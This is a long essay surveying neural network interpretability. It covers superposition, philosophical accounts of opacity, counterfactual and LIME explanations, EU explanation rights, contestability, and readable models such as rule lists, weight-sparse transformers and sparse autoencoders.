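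Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that recognise everyday objects, because much of our knowledge of the world consists of particular facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, for example, and children or clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them must have stored them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things. By comparison, the program that trains such a network takes under 100 lines. They conclude that we understand how networks come about far better than we understand the networks themselves.

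They also mention how many possible games of Go there are, but that number proves little, because a game of any size can have a short winning rule. In Nim, players take turns to remove counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The same rule works for any number of heaps and counters. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and moves so that every column has an even number of ones, which is another use of parity. A player who can do this once can do it on every later turn, and wins. Someone who had watched many expert games without knowing the rule might well have thought that expert play had no short description.

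The argument from Go therefore depends on many people having looked for a short description without finding one. This is good evidence but not a proof, and Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have one. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks briefly, and suggest that researchers could also look for a proof that this is impossible.

Engineers have tried to shrink networks for practical reasons. According to Lillicrap and Kording, networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person reading one number per second could finish in about 28 hours. Yet Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot meaningfully understand these compressed networks either, so size cannot be the whole problem.

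Incompressible content cannot be the whole problem either. The facts in an encyclopedia don't follow from a few principles, but anyone can look up "balloon" and read the entry. If the knowledge in a network is incompressible, a complete account of it has to be long, but each page could still be clear. A network is harder to read than an encyclopedia because it has nothing like the encyclopedia's headings.

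### Units without names

A major reason trained networks are hard to read is that a single unit may respond to unrelated things, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The most widely accepted explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in detail in 2022. Features are the patterns that a network represents internally. When the useful features outnumber the units, the network can represent each feature by a combination of units, and these combinations can overlap.

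The smallest interesting example has three features and only two units, A and B. The activations of the two units are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 that starts at the centre, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If one feature is present, the point lies at the tip of its arrow. If several are present, their arrows add up. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the coordinates of that feature's arrow and adds the products. When only one feature is present, the result is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others, because −0.5 is the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU then turns the negative numbers into 0, which removes the interference.

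| Features present | Unit A | Unit B | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each registers at only half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as when none is present. This does little harm if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one. If each were present half the time, the figure would be only 43%. Most things are absent from most photographs and most sentences, so a network can often make fewer errors with many features that interfere than with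 a few that don't.

Unit A is at −0.5 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is present, so nobody could discover the three features by studying unit A alone. Someone who knew the three arrows could read the network easily, and researchers have developed methods for finding such arrows in real networks.

In a 2026 article published by the research company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata questioned whether superposition is the cause. He argued that a unit's different meanings grow out of one another. In his example, "iy" leads to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains the letters "iy". If he is right, a unit's meanings only look unrelated, and networks may be easier to read than superposition would make them.

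### What a domain expert could add

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, asks which parts of a network stand for something in the subject it deals with. The input and output units do. For example, one may stand for a person's height and another for their weight. He finds no good reason to believe that each of the units and weights in between stands for a particular aspect of the subject. In a simple linear model, by contrast, each coefficient belongs to a named quantity, and a physician can compare it with what she knows about that quantity.

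Duede compares deep networks to highly idealised models such as the lattice gas, which physicists have used to imitate the flow of liquids with a grid of points and simple rules for updating them. The lattice gas can reproduce the overall flow correctly, but anyone who took it for a detailed picture of a liquid would draw false conclusions about what liquids consist of. Duede admits that opacity makes it impossible to check directly what a network's units stand for. His claim is therefore only about what we are entitled to assume, and the units of some networks may turn out to match the subject quite well.

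In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) describes what psychiatrists lose when a model is a deep network. They used to help engineers choose which quantities to extract from brain images, such as the thickness of the cortex, which let them judge the model by the standards of their own field. A deep network builds its own quantities from the pixels, and these may mean nothing to a psychiatrist.

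A cardiologist reads a network's weights no faster than anyone else, so knowing the subject does not help with the network's size. It doesn't make the content shorter either. A Go master knows much of what a Go network has to contain, but the shortcomings of Go manuals suggest that masters cannot state it briefly. An expert might help with naming a network's features. If an engineer isolates one feature of a network that reads heart scans and collects the scans in which it is strongest, a cardiologist may see at once what they have in common when the engineer cannot. But this requires someone who knows enough about networks to isolate the feature, and a feature for which cardiologists have a concept or could form one.

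### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly what is missing. Ratti discusses a definition by Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations before he turned to neural networks. For Humphreys, a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person, given their nature, cannot know everything about the process that matters for drawing knowledge from it. Opacity in this sense depends on the reader, so something could be opaque to every human but clear to a different kind of mind. The definition is also so strict that even Appel and Haken's program might count as opaque, because they could not follow a month of computation step by step.

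Kathleen Creel's distinctions, which Duede and Davey use, are better suited to that case. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know the rules by which it gets from inputs to outputs. It is structurally transparent if they can see how the code carries out those rules. A third level, run-time transparency, concerns what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. Appel and Haken's program was transparent at the first two levels. So is the program that trains a network, which students often write in a first course on machine learning. The trained network is transparent at neither level, even though its weights are open to inspection, because people who don't know which rules it follows can't see how the weights carry them out.

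In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is companies keeping their algorithms secret, which publishing the code would fix. The second is people lacking the training to read code, which teaching them to program would fix. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. A physician who learned to program and had the network's complete file would still face this mismatch.

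Duede argues in a 2022 paper that opacity is not a problem for scientists who use a network's output only as a hint. It becomes a problem when the output is itself the finding, as when a network predicts the shape of a protein, because scientists then need a justification for believing the output and cannot get one by examining the network's reasoning.

His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected, but had only a vague idea how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They then measured how much each geometric quantity affected the network's error, found the three that mattered most, and formed a conjecture about them. They revised the conjecture and proved a theorem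 by ordinary means. Nobody had to understand the network's weights, and the proof doesn't depend on them.

Ratti makes a similar point about cancer research. To explain how the disease works using a model of tumours, biologists would have to match the model's parts, and the relations between them, to biological entities and processes. They cannot do this if the model is opaque. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's types with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti also warns that such tools may lead biologists to focus on prediction and classification and neglect questions about mechanisms.

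According to Duede and Davey, if an opaque network produces a complete proof, mathematicians can check it step by step with an ordinary, well-understood program. They can then know that the theorem is true without knowing how the network found the proof. Physicians have no such program for checking a diagnosis.

### Whether anything is too complex to explain

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. They drew on the philosopher Carl Hempel's classic theory, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances. Replacing one law with a hundred more detailed ones that together imply it makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. One can likewise deduce a neural network's output from all its weights, the input values and the rule that the class with the highest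 score wins. Erasmus and colleagues claim only that this is an explanation, not that it is a good one.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, since something obviously produced the output. He thinks the claim is false if it means people can always give a true description that explains the output.

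One of his reasons for calling it false is that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. This seems to be a mistake, because anyone who has the file can read the network's weights, even though the data don't determine them. His better argument is that weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights is a list of particular facts about one artefact. This is a fair objection to Erasmus and colleagues, who rely on Hempel, but it is weaker against Woodward's account, which accepts a generalisation that holds only across the inputs to one network.

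So a complete and true description exists, and the output follows from it, but it may be useless to a human reader. In the talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines how a bank would respond to a badly written law requiring it to be transparent about its algorithms. The bank would offer every loan applicant a file of several gigabytes with all the arithmetic that led to the decision. This would satisfy the law, and Erasmus and colleagues would have to call it an explanation, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. Lee thinks an explanation is a kind of algorithm, but a short one, because people can manage a few dozen steps of reasoning at best.

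Páez would rather ask whether people understand the system than argue about the word "explanation". He judges understanding by what people can do, for example whether they can correctly infer what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has only the weights can answer any such question perfectly with a computer, but only by running the network again for each input, and she can answer hardly any without one.

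### Why training produces unreadable networks

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn, since the training program is short and people understand it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, reply that training is opaque too. They use a well-known formula from population biology to show how little a short rule may reveal about its results:

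next x = 4 · x · (1 − x)

After ten steps, x is about 0.530 if it starts at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52, a difference nobody could guess from looking at the formula.

Stein and Raidl find something similar in training. Each adjustment to a weight depends on the current values of the other weights and affects the next adjustment to all of them. Small differences can have large effects. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task when researchers drew its initial weights from one random distribution, but failed when they changed a single parameter of that distribution. In another, researchers altered a single training image imperceptibly, and the resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. Experts have all the code and data in such cases, but still choose many settings by trial and error.

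Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its causes would change how networks learn. Their examples show that experts often cannot predict the course of training, but that may change. They suggest looking for a coarser level of description, which has worked for other complex systems. Ecologists cannot predict every hunt by every fox, for example, but they have equations for how predator and prey populations rise and fall.

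Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical that neuroscientists can summarise a brain the way physicists summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. The same objection applies to a trained network, because every unit has its own weights.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, approach the problem from the human side and ask why people want understanding to be simple. They start from the link between prediction and compression. Suppose you have to report every hour whether it is raining. That takes 24 symbols a day. If you discover that a cold front always brings six hours of rain, you can report the hour at which the rain starts and mention only the exceptions. In general, a good model M of some data D keeps the following sum small:

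L(D | M) + λ · L(M)

L(M) is the length of the model's description, and L(D | M) is the length of what we still have to record about the data once we have the model. λ sets how much brevity matters. Kepler's three laws of planetary motion did very well on both terms, because they replaced two decades of observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe and predicted where the planets would be next.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people highly value brevity partly because their memories are limited and partly for social reasons. A doctor has to show a patient in a few sentences that she knows what she is talking about, and a teacher has to pass on what he knows in the time available. Engineers who train a network only to predict well put no such pressure on it, and anyone who needs what it has learned can copy the file. The likely result is what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which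 combines great predictive power with a complexity that nobody can communicate.

This explains why trained networks are hard to read, but it doesn't imply that they have to be. If they are hard to read because training doesn't reward readability, engineers could add such a reward and might get readable networks that work nearly as well. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right that some tasks have no short solution, the same reward would make networks worse at those tasks. Both explanations could be true of different tasks, since a network for tic-tac-toe could be very simple and still never lose.

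## The view that a narrow explanation is enough

Someone whose loan application was rejected wants to understand that one decision, and may not need to know how the network treats other applicants. Many researchers therefore see nothing wrong with an explanation that covers few inputs, provided it serves the reader's purpose.

### The nearest input with a different output

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that a person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires knowing the network's internal logic. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. This counterfactual covers only two inputs, the real one and the changed one, but it is correct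 about both and anyone can understand it.

The search for a counterfactual resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Given an input x and a desired output y′, it looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and the second measures how far the new input is from the original. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical difference between people on variable k. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change count for less when the variable differs widely between people.

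Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income minus 2.5 times her debts comes to at least £25,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000 scores £10,000, so the lender refuses. Let the median absolute deviation be £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt. Each of these changes would bring her score to exactly £25,000:

| Income | Debt | Distance from the real application |
|---|---|---|
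| £45,000 | £8,000 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| £30,000 | £2,000 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| £39,600 | £5,840 | 0.96 + 0.72 = 1.68 |

The first row is the nearest, so the explanation is "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000". With amounts in thousands of pounds, the search stops at an income of £40,000 when λ is 0.01, at £44,500 when λ is 0.1, and at £44,950 when λ is 1. If the formula squared each scaled difference before adding them, the third row would be the nearest, and the applicant would have two changes to make. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it tends to change few variables.

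Which change is nearest depends on the measure of distance. If the median absolute deviation for debt were £5,000, paying off £6,000 would be the nearest change, at a distance of 1.2. The lender would then give the same applicant a different explanation, even though its rule for approving loans had not changed.

Wachter and colleagues studied a small network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for a counterfactual, the smallest change to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. When they measured changes without scaling the variables, the program proposed impossible values, including a grade average of −1.6. Scaling the variables and allowing only the two values for race that occurred in the data fixed this. The network would have given one Black student an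 average prediction if she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is evidence that the network's output depended on race, but they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

They are also cautious about using this search on photographs. With an image classifier, it often finds a change that flips the output but is too slight for people to notice. Such a counterfactual is true, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

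Buijsman objects that such explanations leave the applicant to work out the rule behind the counterfactual. He compares two statements about a window broken by a baseball. "It would have survived a slower ball" is helpful because everyone knows that a fast enough ball breaks glass. "It would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, because the ball would have fallen before reaching the window, but it baffles anyone who doesn't think of gravity. An applicant who is told "£45,000" will probably assume that £50,000 would also be enough, but this need not be true of a network. Buijsman cites experiments in which people guessed such rules wrongly.

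A counterfactual can mislead even an applicant who aims for exactly £45,000. It assumes that everything else stays the same, but she may have to change jobs to earn more, and a new job may count against her. Wachter and colleagues propose giving people several different counterfactuals, some of which change related variables together. This gives the applicant more options and a better basis for guessing the rule.

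### Explanations as idealisations

Unlike a counterfactual, which comes from the network itself, a LIME explanation comes from a second, simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations cannot be trusted. If the second model agreed with the network on every input, it could replace the network. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the network's output on the other 10%, and the reader may not know whether her case is one of them. Rudin prefers models that people can read directly.

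The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that science relies on models that are false in detail. In the ideal gas model, for example, molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Yet the model helps people understand why squeezing a gas at a constant temperature raises its pressure, because it leaves out details that make little difference to that pattern. Fleisher thinks LIME can work in the same way. It treats the network as a weighted sum, which is false, but it may correctly identify what the output depends on near one input. He concludes that a mismatch between how the explanation and the network work is not in itself an objection.

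This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect fidelity. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas model fails, for example at high pressure, whereas LIME's coefficients don't show where they stop being accurate. The comparison with science is therefore a better argument for methods like anchors, which are meant to specify where a simplified explanation applies, than for LIME.

### The reasons people give

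Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, compares networks with the officials they replace. If a town council banned tall buildings, it could publish scans of its members' brains taken during the vote, but residents would learn far more from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority, such as a wish to protect a park. Brains are at least as complicated as these networks, and nobody expects a judge or a loan officer to give a complete account of what their brain did. Zerilli sees no reason, in most cases, to expect more of a network that does the same job.

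He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one can predict a chess program's moves by treating it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. This is far easier than following its code, and works whether or not the program literally wants anything. For a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the equivalent of beliefs would be the facts about a prisoner plus generalisations from training, such as "a serious offence by someone over 21 means high risk". A reader who knows these can predict the rating and judge whether the reasons are acceptable.

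Zerilli requires an explanation to be brief and to let people predict the network's outputs at least as well as officials' stated reasons let people predict officials' decisions. His best example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which the wolves generally stood in snow. LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation covers little of what the network does, but anyone who knows what a wolf is can see from it that the network is using a bad reason.

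Another of his examples is weaker. He says a risk tool with 137 input variables turned out to be predictable from just a person's age and number of previous convictions. But Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, whose 2018 study he cites, showed that a model with those two variables predicted reoffending about as *accurately* as the tool. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people, so this does not show that the simple model explains the tool.

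Zerilli also replies to Rudin's worry about misleading explanations. Suppose a risk tool takes age and criminal history as inputs but not race, and an explanation cites race because all three are correlated in the data. Zerilli grants that this is somewhat misleading, but thinks the explanation is still valuable if it predicts the scores. It may be valuable to a researcher studying the tool's effects, but a prisoner who relied on it would wrongly accuse the company of using race.

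Predictive accuracy is hard for a narrow explanation to achieve. Zerilli accepts that the generalisations behind one output may contradict those behind others, so they support predictions only for similar cases. He also admits that local methods work poorly when many input variables contribute equally, because predicting the output then takes a long list of variables. The classifier that answers "yes" when six of ten variables are on is an example. His defence therefore covers networks whose outputs mostly depend on a few variables, at least near the input in question, and one has to check whether a given network is like that.

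The comparison with people also has limits. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, so London concludes that we should judge medical algorithms by how well they perform, as we judge drugs in trials. Buijsman replies that a doctor who cannot say how a drug works can still say why she chose it for this patient. A diagnostic network takes over part of the doctor's job, not the drug's, so it is fair to ask for reasons. This reply weakens London's argument but fits Zerilli's view that explanations should give reasons rather than mechanisms.

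Buijsman also answers Scott Robbins, who thinks explanations of this kind are pointless. Robbins says people can judge a network's reasons only if they already know which reasons are good, and then they could write those down as rules and do without the network. But people can recognise a bad reason without being able to write down all the good ones. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well, though nobody has managed to write a complete set of rules for driving. Likewise, an expert may be able to reject a network's reason for a diagnosis without being able to write rules that would replace the network.

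Zerilli doesn't think reasons are always enough. An engineer who has to repair a faulty network needs to know how its parts work. An expert can also understand a reason and still be unable to assess it, as when a network relies on a correlation that current knowledge can neither explain nor rule out.

### What European law asks for

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union found on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that the GDPR does give people "a genuine right to an explanation".

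The Austrian customer in this case wanted a phone contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the phone company had refused her for poor credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so she could check the result.

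The Court of Justice rejected both the formula and a list of every step as explanations, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to help people contest a decision, which it considers the explanation's main purpose. The company must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and may not refuse because the calculation is complicated. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation that tells the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

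The judgment supports much of the case for narrow explanations, since it allows something very close to a counterfactual. But the words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation must do more than predict the output. If a tool used age and criminal history, an explanation that cited race would be hard to defend under this standard, however well it predicted the scores.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system on the Act's list, such as one for credit scoring or hiring, in making a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide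 it. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR judgment requires an explanation to include the full computation.

Its starting date is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. Lawyers can argue that the right already applies because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it with confidence until December 2027.

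### Contesting a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that the short explanations now available mostly fail if their purpose is to let people contest decisions, because they provide evidence of a mistake near the person's case but not in the case itself.

Suppose a bank refuses one applicant and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved someone almost identical. If both should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval. LIME has the same weakness. It may show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If it is absurd, the network's estimates are wrong for some application close to hers, but the bank may still be right to refuse hers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for anchors. Since most models make errors somewhere,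 they consider this kind of evidence very weak.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would be stronger. One is disagreement among equally good models. Engineers who train a network again with different random settings get a different network that may be just as accurate. Suppose 70 out of 100 such networks refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision her data justify, at least 30 of the networks are wrong, so a network picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. She can make this argument without any explanation of how the networks work.

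She can also show that the bank's data about her are wrong and that correct data would change the output. Or she can bring evidence the network never received, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay.

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people find errors in their data. Someone who learns that a bank refused her application because of her low income knows to check the income figure first. The counterfactual doesn't prove that the figure is wrong, but it saves her from checking everything the bank holds about her.

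Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask only whether the information is enough to make the company review the decision, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn it. By this lower standard, the right counterfactual can be very effective. If a rejected job applicant can show that he would have got an interview had he been white and otherwise the same, he has strong grounds for a review without knowing anything else about the network.

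Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an applicant named Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Both statements are true, and the extra year may be the smaller change. The first statement tells him what to do before he applies again, but it hides his best reason to complain, which is that his race affected the decision. A company that wants to avoid complaints has a strong reason to give him the first.

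*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) generalises this objection. No single explanation of an output is the correct one, so a company can deploy an accurate classifier and supply explanations that nobody can contest, without even tampering with the explanation method. Zerilli argues that networks of this kind are too simple to have deceptive motives, but the company that chooses the explanation can have them. Human officials can also choose a convenient reason, so the comparison with people offers little reassurance here.

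The most promising reply is to let the affected person choose the question. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting them run it on alternative inputs. Kenji could then test whether changing his race changes the output. He might still miss something, because a network could reject a Black woman if either her race or her sex were changed alone, but accept her if both were changed. With ten such characteristics, each with two possible values, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

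## The view that networks can be made or found readable

Some researchers think people could read networks instead of testing them one counterfactual at a time. They attribute opacity to the way engineers now build and study networks, and expect better methods to reduce or even remove it. Some train models that are readable from the start, while others look for readable parts inside ordinary networks.

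### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin's objection to LIME and similar methods comes with an alternative. For decisions about people's health or freedom, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends models whose own computation serves as the explanation. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

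If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.

Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the entire model, not an approximation of another one, so it covers every defendant with perfect fidelity. A 30-year-old man with three prior offences can see that the model predicts no arrest for him and that one more offence would change the prediction. He can also see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, and can argue that this is unfair.

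A program called CORELS found these rules. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

Fong and Vedaldi used a similar sum to choose explanations, but CORELS uses its sum to choose the model itself. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule lowers the total only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. CORELS also proves that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total.

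Rudin argues that such a simple model need not be less accurate than a complex one, though many people assume it must be. On the Florida data, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the 137-variable risk tool in Zerilli's example. A court could also replace COMPAS with the two-variable model from the same example, which further supports her view. Rudin argues more generally that when the input variables already mean something, as age does, complex methods rarely do much better than simple ones. If many different models are about equally accurate, there is also a fair chance that at least one is simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, complains that most people never try to build a readable model, and doubts that any high-stakes decision requires an unreadable one.

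Her case is strong for records with a few dozen named variables but much weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing. Her own example for photographs is a neural network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures. The explanation "this head looks like that head" is easy to follow, but the network computes the likeness with many layers of ordinary weights, so its measure of similarity may differ from ours. Nobody has written a short rule list that plays Go well or writes computer programs, and nobody will if Lillicrap and Kording are right about how much information such a system needs.

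### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable without giving up neural networks. A language model predicts how a text continues, and current ones are mostly transformers, a type of deep network. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each place in the list is called a channel. Some layers consist of ordinary units, which read from a token's list and add to it. Attention layers sit between them and copy information from one token's list to another's. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes a query for the token that receives information and a key for each token that might supply it. The better a token's key matches the query, the more the head copies of that token's value, which is the information it supplies.

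Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python programs. After each weight update, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

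They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task they searched for a circuit, the part of the network that carries it out. They looked for the smallest set of units and channels that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation.

One task is to close a Python string, which can be enclosed in single or double quotation marks as long as the two marks match. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (single units or channels) and nine connections. At the opening mark, two units in an early layer produce two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The last token has a constant positive query, which matches the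 key at the opening mark, so the head copies the value from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the network close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

Freezing everything outside the circuit left the network's performance on the task intact, but freezing the circuit's few nodes ruined it. However, the explanation is complete only for this task, which uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

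Another circuit determines whether a Python list ends with one square bracket or two, which are needed if the list is inside another list. The circuit produces a signal at every opening bracket, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates the two cases. With 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the network should make a mistake.

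Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would confuse the sparse model, and confirmed this on the full network. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same error. Gao and colleagues also fooled the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These are answers to what-if questions of the kind Woodward requires, and they apply to inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

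On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted its training texts equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes it more readable but less capable. Making the network bigger without adding non-zero weights improves both readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

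Reading the circuits was also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three, which they had picked because they looked simple. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". Their results show that training for readability can work, at least in small models, but Rudin's claim that readability requires no trade-off does not carry over to transformers.

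Single weights may also be readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, far more than in an ordinary network. A weight stays the same for every input, so an explanation of one can be very general, but the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

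Gao and colleagues also want to use sparse models to understand existing ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they gave the ordinary model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, translated that change, and applied it to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

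### Separating features

In their 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed taking an ordinary trained network apart into features and the circuits that connect them. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, for example, they found a unit that responds to cars by combining the outputs of units for windows and wheels, with the windows above the wheels. But many units responded to several unrelated things. Olah and others attributed this to superposition, in which features are spread over many units, so they needed a way to recover those features.

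The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features. It has many more features than the layer has units, but uses only a few at a time. From a list of activations x, it computes a strength for each feature, and from these strengths f it builds an approximation x̂ of the original list:

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f

D contains one arrow for each feature, like the arrows in the earlier example with two units and three features. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise, on average over many inputs,

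‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f1 + f2 + … + fn)

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the approximation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Engineers usually fix the length of the arrows, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the arrows longer and the strengths smaller.

In that example, the two units had activations of (−0.5, 0.87) when only feature 2 was present. The strengths (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) both reproduce these activations exactly, because the second set only adds 0.5 of each arrow, and equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. The first term is zero for both, but the penalty is λ for (0, 1, 0) and 2.5λ for (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), so training pushes towards the description that uses one feature.

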